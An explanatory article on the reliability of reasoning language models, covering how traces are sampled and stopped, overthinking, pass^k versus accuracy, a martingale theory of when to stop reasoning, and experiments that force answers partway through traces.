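# Reliability of reasoning models beyond accuracy: stopping decisions, self-consistency failures and deployment

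## What reasoning models do and how reliability differs from accuracy

A reasoning model is a language model trained to generate intermediate reasoning before its final answer. Given a mathematics problem, it first writes a reasoning trace, in which it tries approaches, checks results and sometimes starts over, and then writes a short answer. The trace is often thousands of tokens long (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Researchers who sample several traces for the same question often call each one a chain.

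Developers mostly compare these models by accuracy, the share of test questions that a model answers correctly, but accuracy leaves out much that users depend on. A model can reach the right answer and then reason its way to a wrong one. It can give different answers when asked the same question twice, keep reasoning without answering, or answer a question that has no answer. Research on the reliability of reasoning models studies these failures, and much of it concerns when a reasoning trace ends.

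### How a model writes a trace

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything written so far. The software that runs the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and". Both "eggs" and "butter" are plausible next words, and the choice can differ between runs.

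A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The model gives each token a score z, and the probability of drawing that token is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the draw on the highest-scoring tokens. At temperature 0, the software always takes the top token, which is called greedy decoding. DeepSeek tested its reasoning model R1 at a temperature of 0.6 because greedy decoding made long outputs more repetitive (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

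Every token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a small difference early in a trace can grow. For example, one run might continue with the algebra while another samples the word "alternatively" and switches to a geometric argument. A thousand tokens later, the two may have little in common and may end in different answers.

Some of this variation remains even at temperature 0, which should in theory remove it. Companies process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), quoting a post by the company Thinking Machines Lab, says commercial services return different outputs for identical inputs mainly because server load, and therefore batch size, varies. A rounding difference changes which token is chosen only when the two most likely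 tokens are almost tied. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), such near-ties are common in reasoning models.

### How a trace ends

Reasoning models typically stop thinking by generating an end-of-thinking token, as *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes. This token is part of the model's vocabulary, so it has some probability at every step, and the trace ends when the software samples it. The stopping decision, the choice between answering now and reasoning further, therefore comes from the same process that selects words. No separate component first checks whether the current answer is right. Because sampling is random, two runs on the same question can stop at different points, just as they can differ in wording.

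A trace can also end because it hits a token cap, the maximum output length allowed. DeepSeek capped R1's outputs at 32,768 tokens on every benchmark. If the cap cuts off a trace partway through, the model gives no final answer, and a grader marks the question wrong.

The remaining possibility is an outside rule, in which software watches the trace and closes it while leaving room for an answer. The simplest rule counts tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues introduced one such method, budget forcing, in *s1* (2025), and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes how it can impose a maximum or a minimum. To impose a maximum, the software appends the end-of-thinking token, optionally followed by "Final Answer:", and the model continues as though it had stopped on its own. To impose a minimum, the software blocks the end-of-thinking token and can append "Wait" instead, after which the reasoning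 resumes. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) uses a gentler version, in which the software starts raising the probability of a closing tag near 95% of the budget and inserts one at the limit. Other rules, usually called early-exit rules, look for some signal that the model is ready to answer.

Researchers also measure a trace by stopping it at some point and making the model answer at once, which yields a forced answer. *ThinkJev* (2026) shows how to do this with little compute. Its software samples a single trace and, at checkpoints such as 128, 256 and 512 tokens, copies the model's stored state, appends a sentence that ends the thinking, and reads the answer from the copy. The original trace continues unaffected, so one run gives a series of answers, from the one the model gives with no reasoning to the one it gives at the end.

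### Why the traces became long

Long traces are largely a product of training. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* presented o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI reported that o1 performed better both with more of this training and with more time thinking about each question. OpenAI hid the raw traces and showed users a summary.

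DeepSeek published more of its recipe in January 2025. For R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, a fixed template told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The training procedure sampled 16 outputs for each question and scored them by rule, with equal weight on two things: whether the final answer was correct, and whether the output followed the format. It then compared each output with the others in its group. If r is an output's reward, its "advantage" is

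(r − the group's mean reward) / (the group's standard deviation),

and training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely.

Suppose 12 of the 16 outputs are correct, all 16 follow the format, and a correct answer is worth one point. Each correct output gets an advantage of about +0.58, whether its trace is 800 or 20,000 tokens long, and each wrong one gets about −1.73. An output that declines to answer gets the same −1.73 as a confident mistake. The main incentive to stop came from the maximum length, since an output that reached the limit before giving its answer could not earn the point.

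Under this reward, the average response grew longer as training went on. DeepSeek also noticed a sudden rise in the word "wait" in the traces. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that "wait" and "alternatively" often mark a point where the model goes back over earlier work. R1 itself went through further stages, with added rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and keeping to one language. None of these rewarded stopping at the right time, and DeepSeek lists excessive reasoning on simple questions among R1's limitations. Both o1 and R1 are old by now, but they illustrate why a system trained to produce right answers need not be good at detecting when it has one.

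### Accuracy, pass@k and pass^k

Much of the evidence on reasoning models comes from a few text-only benchmarks:

- GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and most studies use its hardest subset, GPQA Diamond.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a competition for strong high-school students with 15 problems per paper, each with a whole number as its answer.
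- MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection of competition mathematics.

Because outputs vary, careful evaluators run each question several times. DeepSeek, for instance, drew 64 responses per question on AIME and GPQA and averaged their correctness. That average estimates accuracy, which papers often report as pass@1. It combines how many questions a model can answer correctly with how reliably it answers each one.

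Two further measures pull these apart. Let p be the probability that a model answers a particular question correctly on a single run, and assume that runs are independent. Then:

- accuracy is the average of p over all questions;
- pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k;
- pass^k, the probability that all k attempts are correct, is the average of p^k.

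Pass@k is older than pass^k. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces it to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on Codex, a model that writes code. Pass@k suits tasks where a program can test every attempt and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for tasks such as customer service, where each customer gets one attempt and nobody filters out the failures.

Two models can have the same average accuracy but differ in consistency. Model A is always right on 90% of questions and always wrong on the other 10%, while Model B has a 90% chance of being right on every question.

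| | Accuracy | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Model B | 90% | 65.6% | 99.99% |

For model A, repetition changes nothing. For model B, the chance of four correct answers in a row is 0.9^4, or about 66%, and the chance of four wrong ones is 0.1^4, or one in ten thousand. A single run of the benchmark would give both models a score of about 90%. Model A gets the same questions wrong every time, so a user could in principle learn which questions not to give it. Model B can get any question wrong, including one it answered correctly an hour ago, but a user with a good way of checking answers could remove nearly all of its errors by asking again.

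These two models are the extreme cases. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that, for a given average success rate, pass^k is lowest when every case has that rate, as in model B. Because p^k is never larger than p, pass^k cannot exceed accuracy, and model A reaches that limit. An accuracy of 90% is therefore compatible with any pass^4 from 66% to 90%. For example, a model that is always right on 80% of questions and right half the time on the rest has 90% accuracy and a pass^4 of about 81%.

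Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k from n runs, c of which succeed, by dividing the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes by the number of ways to choose k from all n. The more obvious method, raising the observed success rate to the power k, gives too high a figure on average. With 6 successes in 8 runs and k = 4, the first method gives 15/70, or 21%, and the second gives 32%. The runs must also be independent attempts at the same question. *Beyond Pass@k* criticizes putting the test cases for a single program into the formula as if they were separate attempts.

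A perfect record over a few runs is weak evidence of a model's reliability on any one question. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that when every run succeeds, the estimated standard error is zero even though the true success probability may be below one. Over four runs per question, Model B would be correct every time on about two questions in three.

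### Four failures

Accuracy records whether the final answer matched the key. At least four different failures can lie behind a miss, or escape the score altogether.

A model can reach the correct answer in its trace and then keep reasoning. This is verbose overthinking if the final answer is still right, since the extra reasoning only adds time and expense, and harmful overthinking if the final answer is wrong. A grader who sees only final answers cannot tell whether the model found the correct answer and lost it or never found it, so researchers use forced answers. Their estimates of how often harmful overthinking occurs differ widely.

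The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how small versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, kept reasoning indefinitely on some prompts and never produced the tag that closes their reasoning. The evaluators imposed a limit of 32,000 thinking tokens, which they called generous but arbitrary. When a model doesn't stop on its own, its reported accuracy depends partly on the limit the evaluators chose.

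A model can answer when it should abstain, meaning decline to answer or say that the question can't be answered as posed. If a question says only that a train left at noon and covered 240 kilometres, a model that gives its speed as 80 kilometres per hour has made up an arrival time. GPQA, AIME and MATH-500 give almost no information about this failure because their questions are meant to have answers. They count an abstention as wrong and a lucky guess as correct.

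Finally, a model may give different answers to the same question on different runs, or end a single run with an answer that contradicts its own trace. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu et al., 2026) calls the second problem a think-answer mismatch. Pass^k is sensitive to inconsistency between runs, but it also measures correctness. A model that gives the same wrong answer on four runs scores zero on that question, even though its answers are consistent.

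The failures overlap. A model that reaches a correct answer in two runs but keeps it in only one is also inconsistent. A trace that never ends may still contain the correct answer.

### Two meanings of "self-consistency"

A model that avoids this last failure is self-consistent, meaning that it gives the same answer across runs and that its answer agrees with its own reasoning. The literature also uses "self-consistency" for a method that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022, which samples several chains of reasoning for a question and returns the most common final answer. OpenAI and DeepSeek report the same procedure as "consensus" or "cons@64", for 64 samples. "Majority voting" is a plainer name for the method and leaves "self-consistency" free for the property.

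Majority voting can find the right answer even when a model's individual runs often disagree. Suppose that a model gives the right answer on 40% of runs, one wrong answer on 35% and another on 25%. A vote over enough samples will almost always return the right answer, although two single runs agree only about 35% of the time. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) distinguish voting within a system from consistency across repeated runs of that system. A method may sample many chains internally and still return different answers when rerun, and detecting this requires rerunning the whole system under identical conditions.

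## The theory of when to stop reasoning

Whether ending a trace early improves accuracy depends on two probabilities, which Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) call the commitment and the verdict in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*. At a given point in the trace, the commitment is the probability that the answer the model would give if stopped there is correct, and the verdict is the probability that the answer it would reach by continuing to the end is correct. Stopping there gives better accuracy on average than continuing if the commitment is higher, and worse accuracy if the verdict is higher.

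In symbols, let F_t stand for everything the model has written up to step t, where a step can be a paragraph or a fixed number of tokens. Let Y be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The verdict is the expected value of Y given the text so far:

Φ_t = E[Y | F_t].

The commitment at the same step is π_t. When the trace ends, at step τ, the current answer is the final answer, so the commitment and the verdict both equal Y.

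### Same forecast, opposite decisions

Zhou and colleagues give an example of two traces that each have a 50% chance of ending with the right answer. If the model answered now, it would be right 75% of the time in trace A and 25% of the time in trace B. Continuing would therefore lower the chance of a right answer in A and raise it in B, so the right decision is to stop A and continue B.

Several common tools estimate only the verdict, so even a perfect estimate would give the same number for A and B. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict whether a trace will end correctly. Developers often train process reward models, which score the steps of a trace, on the share of continuations from each step that end correctly. That share is also an estimate of the verdict.

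The commitment alone also isn't enough to decide whether to stop, because a commitment of 75% favors stopping if the verdict is 50% but continuing if the verdict is 90%.

A commitment of 75% makes sense if the software samples the forced answer at random, even though each answer is either right or wrong. With greedy decoding, the commitment should be either 0% or 100%. When it is 100%, the gap between commitment and verdict is the probability that the model will end up wrong after having been right. When it is 0%, continuing cannot make the expected result worse. Telling which case applies requires the answer key, which a system in use doesn't have.

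### The verdict as a martingale

One might hope to detect harmful overthinking by tracking the verdict over time, on the theory that it should sink as the model reasons itself out of a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues prove that an exact verdict has no such predictable decline. It is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value, given everything known so far, equals its current value:

E[Φ_{t+1} | F_t] = E[ E[Y | F_{t+1}] | F_t ] = E[Y | F_t] = Φ_t.

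The middle step uses the tower property, a standard rule of probability. The next forecast depends on what the model writes next, but its average over everything the model might write, weighted by probability, equals the current forecast.

Suppose the forecast is 50% and the next paragraph of reasoning will settle a doubtful piece of algebra. The forecast will rise to 80% if the algebra works out and fall to 20% if it doesn't. The two outcomes must be equally likely, because otherwise an accurate forecast would not be 50% now. If an observer could tell that the forecast was going to fall on average, an accurate forecast would already be lower.

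The forecast probability that a trace's final answer will be correct changes as the trace continues and always ends at 0 or 1, but its average change is zero whether further reasoning helps or hurts. If the current answer is correct but the trace has an 80% chance of ending with a wrong one, the forecast is already 20%. The forecast is also 20% if the current answer is wrong and has a 20% chance of being corrected. A stable forecast is therefore no evidence that further reasoning is harmless.

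Even a complete record of the verdict is not enough to determine when to stop reasoning. Zhou and colleagues show this by extending their example to a two-step trace in which nothing about the final result is known until the last step.

| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 (end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, both traces | 50% | 50% | 0% or 100% |
| Commitment, trace A | 50% | 75% | 0% or 100% |
| Commitment, trace B | 50% | 25% | 0% or 100% |

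The verdicts match at steps 0 and 1, and both traces have the same chance of ending at 100%. Yet stopping at step 1 gains 25 percentage points in trace A and loses 25 in trace B.

### The value of stopping

Unlike the verdict, the commitment can move in a predictable direction. Zhou and colleagues split each change in it into an expected part, which they call drift, and a surprise that averages zero. The drift at step t is

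b_t = E[π_{t+1} − π_t | F_t].

It is positive when the next step should improve the current answer and negative when it should make the answer worse. Adding up the expected changes from step t to the end gives the expected final commitment minus the current one. Since the final commitment equals Y, its expected value is the verdict, and so

π_t − Φ_t = −E[b_t + b_{t+1} + … + b_{τ−1} | F_t].

The gap between commitment and verdict is thus the total expected loss still to come. In trace A, the drift is +25 points at step 0 and −25 at step 1. At step 0 the gap is zero because the gain and the loss cancel. At step 1 only the loss remains, so the gap is 25 points. Negative drift at one step does not by itself justify stopping, because later steps may gain back more than that step loses.

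The same gap gives the accuracy that a stopping rule gains. Let S be the step at which the rule stops a trace, using only the text available by then, and let C be 1 if the answer it returns is correct. Then

E[C − Y] = E[π_S − Φ_S].

A trace that the rule lets run to its natural end contributes zero. A rule that stops 10% of traces early, at points where the gap is 20 points, raises overall accuracy by 2 points. If it also stops 30% of traces at points where continuing would have gained 10 points, it loses 3 points, for a net loss of 1. A rule can gain accuracy only at points where the remaining drift is negative on balance, so the total expected loss at such points limits what any rule can achieve. If the drift were zero everywhere, no rule based on the text so far could change average accuracy, just as no strategy for leaving a fair game changes a gambler's expected winnings.

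These are averages over possible continuations, whereas harmful overthinking happens in a particular trace. If the commitment is 60% and the verdict is 90%, continuing is the right choice, but some traces that would have given a correct answer if stopped there can still end with a wrong one. Finding such a trace afterwards does not show that a sensible rule would have stopped it.

### The price of further reasoning

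So far, reasoning has been free. Zhou and colleagues add a cost by letting K be the amount of further computation and λ its price per unit. The value of continuing to the end is then

Φ_S − π_S − λE[K | F_S].

Suppose a correct answer is worth $1 to the user. If the model answers now, it has a 90% chance of being correct; if it finishes the trace, which takes another 4,000 tokens on average, the chance rises to 92%. Continuing therefore adds two cents of expected value. At $10 per million tokens, it costs four cents, so the system should stop and accept slightly lower accuracy. At $2 per million, it costs 0.8 cents, so the system should continue. The break-even price is $5 per million. If a correct answer were worth $100, the break-even price would be $500 per million, and the system should continue at either price.

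The price of tokens also helps distinguish verbose overthinking from harmful overthinking. Overthinking is only verbose when the trace is certain to keep its correct answer, because the gap is then zero and only the price of tokens can justify stopping. If the gap is positive, the overthinking is harmful, and stopping would be worthwhile even if tokens were free.

### Classical optimal stopping

Optimal stopping theory is about how to weigh a payoff available now against an uncertain later one. According to *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, an online textbook, the field grew out of Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s on when a statistician has collected enough data. Chow, Robbins and Siegmund summarized its development in *Great Expectations: The Theory of Optimal Stopping* (1971), which Zhou and colleagues trace their comparison to.

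In one standard problem, someone selling a house receives an offer each day and pays a fixed cost for each day of waiting. In another, an author pays for each proofreading and for every misprint left in the manuscript. The second problem is closer to reasoning, since each pass takes effort and may improve the result. But proofreading in that problem only removes errors, whereas a reasoning model can also introduce them. Some versions of the house problem let the seller go back to an earlier offer, and the seller knows which one was highest. Software can also go back to an earlier forced answer, but there is no certainty about which one was correct. *Optimal Stopping and Applications* replaces any payoff that is unknown at the time of the decision with its expected value given the observations so far. For a reasoning trace, where a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, that expected value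 is the commitment.

The classical theory also shows a limit of comparing commitment with verdict. The verdict assumes that the model will run to the end, but the system may be able to stop at some intermediate point. In trace A at step 0, stopping now and running to the end both give 50%. The best plan is to continue for one step and then stop, which gives 75%. The optimal rule therefore compares the payoff now with the payoff from continuing and stopping at the best later time. With a token cap, one can compute it backwards from the last step. Leaving out the cost of tokens, the value V_t of being at step t is

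V_t = max(π_t, E[V_{t+1} | F_t]).

Leaving costs aside, a verdict above the commitment is therefore always a reason to continue, because reasoning to the end beats stopping now. When the commitment is above the verdict, stopping now beats reasoning to the end, but continuing for a while and then stopping might still be better.

A rule that looks only one step ahead can stop too early. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a later chapter of the same textbook, gives the example of payoffs that run 1, 0, 2 and then 0 forever. The rule stops at the first payoff, although waiting for the third would double the return. The chapter credits Chow and Robbins (1961), in *A Martingale System Theorem and Applications*, with identifying a class of problems, called monotone, where this cannot happen. In these problems, once the one-step comparison favours stopping, it favours stopping at every later step,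 whatever happens in between. If there is also a last step, the one-step rule is optimal. Reasoning traces need not meet the monotone condition. A model may set aside a correct answer to test another method and then return to it, so that the drift is negative for a while and positive afterwards.

### Accuracy among traces still running

Estimating the gap directly is laborious, and many researchers have instead plotted accuracy against the number of tokens used. They force an answer from every trace still running at 1,000 tokens, then from every trace still running at 2,000, and so on. Such curves often fall at long lengths. Because each point covers a different set of traces, the fall does not by itself show that reasoning too long makes answers worse.

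Take four traces that are all running at 1,000 tokens. Three have the correct answer, and two of those three finish before 2,000.

| | Answer at 1,000 tokens | Answer at 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trace 1 | correct | already finished |
| Trace 2 | correct | already finished |
| Trace 3 | correct | correct |
| Trace 4 | wrong | wrong |

Accuracy among running traces falls from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. If the finished traces stay in the count with their final answers, accuracy stays at 75%.

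Zhou and colleagues turn this into an exact formula, the survivorship decomposition. Let A(T) be 1 if the forced answer at length T is correct, and let M(T) be the average of A(T) over traces that are still running at T, that is, M(T) = E[A(T) | τ ≥ T]. For a later length T′, the change in the curve is M(T′) − M(T). Now consider the accuracy at the earlier length T of only those traces that will still be running at T′, which is E[A(T) | τ ≥ T′]. Subtracting this quantity from M(T′) and adding it back gives

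M(T′) − M(T) = (E[A(T′) | τ ≥ T′] − E[A(T) | τ ≥ T′]) + (E[A(T) | τ ≥ T′] − M(T)).

The first bracket compares the same traces at two lengths, so it measures how the extra reasoning changed their answers. The second measures the effect of removing finished traces at a fixed length. In the example, the first bracket is 50% − 50% = 0 and the second is 50% − 75% = −25 points. The second bracket is usually negative because models tend to finish easy problems early and get them right, which leaves harder problems in the sample.

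The curve can fall even while answers improve. Suppose ten traces are running, eight of them correct, and six of the correct ones finish. Two of the remaining four are correct, and further reasoning corrects one more. Accuracy among running traces falls from 80% to 75%. In the decomposition, better answers add 25 points and the change in which traces are left subtracts 30.

The first bracket is the share of traces that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong. A value of zero could mean that no answer changed, or that a tenth of the traces improved and another tenth got worse. The decomposition can therefore show that a falling curve is not due to answers getting worse overall, but it cannot rule out harmful overthinking in some traces.

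### Assumptions and the size of the gap

The verdict is defined only for a fixed way of continuing, including the model, the sampling temperature and the remaining token budget. A trace 500 tokens from its cap may have a low verdict that would rise if the cap were doubled. The martingale result does not apply across such a change, because the verdicts before and after it are forecasts of different things.

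The commitment likewise depends on a fixed way of eliciting an answer. Changing the closing sentence might turn a considered answer into a guess, which would change the gap. The result equating the gap with future drift also requires the last forced answer to count as the final answer. If evaluators instead mark a trace wrong because it hit its cap without answering, even though a forced answer might have been right, part of the measured gap comes from the scoring rather than the reasoning.

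Finally, the martingale result applies to an exact forecast that uses the whole history of the trace. Zhou and colleagues show how a forecast based only on the latest observation can move predictably. Suppose that a final answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, and that an early clue points to the truth 80% of the time. If the clue suggests that the answer is right, the forecast probability that it is right becomes 80%. If the next observation contains no information about the clue, a forecast based on that observation alone returns to 50%. Each forecast is correct given the information it uses, yet anyone who remembered the clue could have predicted the 30-point fall. Many probes read only the model's current internal state, so predictable movement in their output does not necessarily mean that the reasoning is harmful. Zhou and colleagues' verdict probes did move predictably, but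 the researchers could not determine whether missing history or estimation error was responsible.

These results don't establish the size or sign of the gap in a real model. The mathematics is standard, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, and it holds whether a model nearly always improves its answers or regularly makes them worse. To estimate the gap at a given point, a researcher can force an answer there, sample several fresh continuations from the same text, and compare how often the forced answer and the continuations are correct. This requires an answer key and a choice of points that doesn't depend on how the original traces ended. Studying only traces that ended wrong tends to select points where continuing is unusually risky.

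## Experiments that force an answer partway through

A researcher can measure whether further reasoning helped or hurt by cutting a saved trace at many points and forcing an answer at each. Grading these answers against the answer key might give the sequence wrong, wrong, correct, correct, wrong. In this case, the model could have given the right answer at the third or fourth cut but ended with a wrong one.

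The model writes a forced answer in response to an unusual prompt, so the answer may differ from what it would have said unprompted. Zhou and colleagues checked this on 160 truncated traces. In about 30% of them, the model went on to answer without being forced, and in those cases the forced and unforced answers were both right or both wrong 85.7% of the time. Sampling the forced answer at random, instead of always taking the most likely token, changed accuracy by only 0.7 points. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the details of how the answer is forced matter little. That is fair for averages, where errors in both directions can cancel, but less reassuring for a count of traces that were correct at some point, because a single accidental success adds a trace to that count.

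### Stopping at the first correct answer

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) report the largest estimates of harm. They split each trace at its line breaks and forced an answer before the first line and after every line. To force an answer, they appended text that began "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem". A second, smaller model then extracted the answer for grading.

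The researchers compared the accuracy of the full traces with that of oracle stopping, which ends each trace at the first point where the forced answer is correct. Oracle stopping requires the answer key, so nobody could use it in practice. It measures how much accuracy a model would gain if it never lost a correct answer. The harm rate is the share of all traces that gave a correct forced answer at some point and a wrong answer at the end. These are the results for two models on text-only questions, in percent:

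| Model and benchmark | No reasoning | Full trace | Oracle stopping | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0 | 55.8 | 77.9 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 91.7 | 33.3 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3 | 64.4 | 84.7 | 20.3 |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1 | 38.9 | 72.2 | 33.3 |

Apart from rounding, the harm rate equals the difference between the two columns before it, because the oracle is scored as correct on every trace that ended correctly and on every trace that was correct earlier but ended wrong. The accuracy gain and the harm rate are therefore the same measurement, so neither is independent evidence for the other.

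The AIME figures may come from very few traces. Caldarella and colleagues do not give the number of problems or runs, but a single run of AIME 2025's 30 problems could not produce Qwen3's final accuracy of 58.3%. The smallest number of traces that fits all of Qwen3's AIME percentages is 12, with 7 correct at the end and 11 correct at some point. For InternS1, it is 18, with 7 and 13 correct. Two runs of the full set for Qwen3 and three for InternS1 would also fit. If Qwen3 had only 12 traces, its harm rate is 4 in 12, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 61%.

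Most of the study concerns questions about images. On six benchmarks of diagrams, charts and visual mathematics, oracle stopping beat the full traces of five models by nearly 10 points on average. The gain ranged from about 4 points on easy diagram questions to 23 points for one model on competition mathematics with figures. The researchers also had another model classify 4,842 traces that reached a correct answer and then lost it. It mostly attributed the losses to misread images and faulty logic, and arithmetic errors were never the largest category. In one trace, the model correctly counted six missing bricks in a wall, but then counted only two on the right-hand side and changed its answer to five.

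Caldarella and colleagues also report that the probability of still being correct falls to about 0.2 roughly 100 lines after the first correct answer. Few traces can have lasted that long, since the image models wrote about 17 lines on average. Of all traces from these models, 66.5% ended correctly and 10.1% reached a correct answer but then lost it, so about 87% of the traces that were ever correct ended correctly.

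### How hindsight inflates the gain

Oracle stopping picks the best moment in each trace after the fact, which produces a gain even when further reasoning does no harm on average. Suppose a model picks an answer to a four-option question at random, then halfway through its trace switches to a different option, also at random. Its answer is right 25% of the time before the switch and 25% of the time after it, so stopping at the halfway point would gain nothing. But in 50% of traces one of the two answers is right, so the oracle scores 50%, and the 25% of traces that switch away from the right answer count as harmful overthinking.

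Another quarter of the traces go from wrong to right. Full-trace accuracy already includes these corrections, so the oracle's gain counts every loss without subtracting any corrections. The corrections matter just as much as the losses to a user deciding whether to let a model continue.

The oracle is still useful because no stopping rule that chooses among the same forced answers can beat it. A small oracle gain is therefore good evidence that better stopping would recover little accuracy. A large gain is harder to interpret, since it could come from correct solutions that the model abandoned or from unstable guesses that happened to be right for a while.

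### Fresh continuations from a correct answer

Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their starting points without looking at how the traces ended. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, and forced an answer every 512 tokens on problems from MATH-500. Their starting points were the first correct forced answer in each trace that had one at or before 2,048 tokens, which gave 379 points. From each point, they sampled four new continuations with the same settings and the same remaining token budget.

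All 379 starting answers were correct, so the average loss from continuing equals the share of continuations that ended wrong, which was 3.6% (95% interval 2.2% to 5.2%). In the theory's terms, the commitment at these points was 100% and the average verdict was about 96%.

The losses were concentrated at a few points. At 348 points, all four continuations kept the correct answer. One of the four lost it at 18 points, and at least two lost it at 13. Four continuations are too few to show that a point is safe, because if each had a 20% risk of losing the answer, all four would still keep it about 41% of the time. But the concentration also appears in a larger sample. Zhou and colleagues ran 367 of the harder problems eight times each and found an early correct answer followed by a wrong final one in 100 of 2,936 traces, or 3.4%. Ten problems accounted for 40 of those 100 traces. Five problems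 showed the loss in at least five of their eight runs, which would almost never happen if every problem carried the same risk.

For most problems, then, the average overstates the danger of continuing, and for a few it greatly understates it. Stopping would have been the right decision at the 12 starting points whose original traces had ended wrong. Even so, new continuations from those points kept the correct answer 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% from all the others.

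These losses apply only to points where the current answer is known to be correct. A rule without the answer key would also stop some traces at wrong answers that the model would have corrected. Zhou and colleagues therefore also calculated an oracle gain by choosing the best of the 512-token checkpoints in each trace. Accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 77.5% to 80.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model. They conclude that early stopping can add at most about two points of accuracy in this setting.

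That ceiling is uncertain because each gain comes from only two traces, out of 110 in the first comparison and 80 in the second. The 95% intervals are 0 to 4.5 points and 0 to 6.2 points. But even the upper ends are far below the 20 to 33 points that Caldarella and colleagues report for text-only questions.

### A misleading hint

A forced answer can also become wrong while the model is still likely to reach the right one if it continues reasoning. Zhou and colleagues showed this by inserting a false correction into the reasoning at 90 of their 379 points. Each correction included a claim that the model had made an error and a wrong value for the answer. They used either a wrong answer that the model had given on the same problem or a whole number next to the right answer.

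All the forced answers were correct before the hint, but only 32.2% were correct immediately after it, and 64.4% repeated the hinted value. When the researchers let the model continue after the hint, 93.6% of its traces ended correctly and only 5.0% ended with the hinted value. Without the hint, 94.4% of traces from the same points ended correctly.

Continuing was clearly the right decision here, even though the model's current answer had just gone wrong. If a wrong number in the last few lines can determine the forced answer, a right number that the model is only trying out might do the same. An experiment that forces an answer after every line would then record that the model had reached the correct answer and lost it on the next line. Zhou and colleagues inserted only wrong values, so nobody has yet shown that this happens. Their test also doesn't measure how well models recover from mistakes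 that they derive themselves, which may be harder to notice than a wrong value that appears suddenly.

### Falling curves in six models

With forced answers, researchers can also apply the survivorship decomposition, which separates changes in the answers from changes in which traces are still running. Zhou and colleagues applied it to six models on MATH-500 and summed the changes between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The figures are in percentage points, and small discrepancies are due to rounding.

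| Model | Change in the curve | From changed answers | From traces finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| R1-distilled Llama, 8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

In all six models, the traces that kept going improved their answers on balance. The curve rose for Qwen3.5 but still fell for the other five, because traces that finished early were more often correct. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's curve also fell on OlympiadBench, a set of harder olympiad problems, where changed answers raised it by 7.3 points and the traces that finished lowered it by 11.7.

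The evidence is weaker for very long traces. With the token cap raised to 16,384, the curve fell by 28.6 points beyond 4,096 tokens, and most of that fall came from traces finishing. Changed answers contributed an estimated gain of 7.9 points, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of 4.4 to a gain of 21.8, so it is unclear whether answers improved or got worse on balance at those lengths.

### Exits at random points

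One forced answer at each cut isn't enough to tell a real decline from the randomness of sampling. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, therefore cut traces at random positions and sampled eight answers at each. They tested models with up to 20 billion parameters on five benchmarks: AIME 2026, MATH-500, MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from many subjects), TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems).

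For each trace, the researchers took every pair of cuts, recorded how far the success rate dropped from the earlier cut to the later one, and averaged these drops, counting a rise as zero. If the success rates at three cuts are 50%, 100% and 75%, the only drop is 25 points, between the second and third cuts, so the average over the three pairs is 8.3 points.

Some drops will appear by chance. If the true success rate is 50% throughout, eight answers might include five correct ones at one cut and three at the next. To estimate this effect, the researchers fitted each trace with the best curve that never declines, simulated the noise around it, and subtracted the simulated drop from the observed one. The remaining drop averaged 1.17 points. The largest reported was 3.55 points, for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA.

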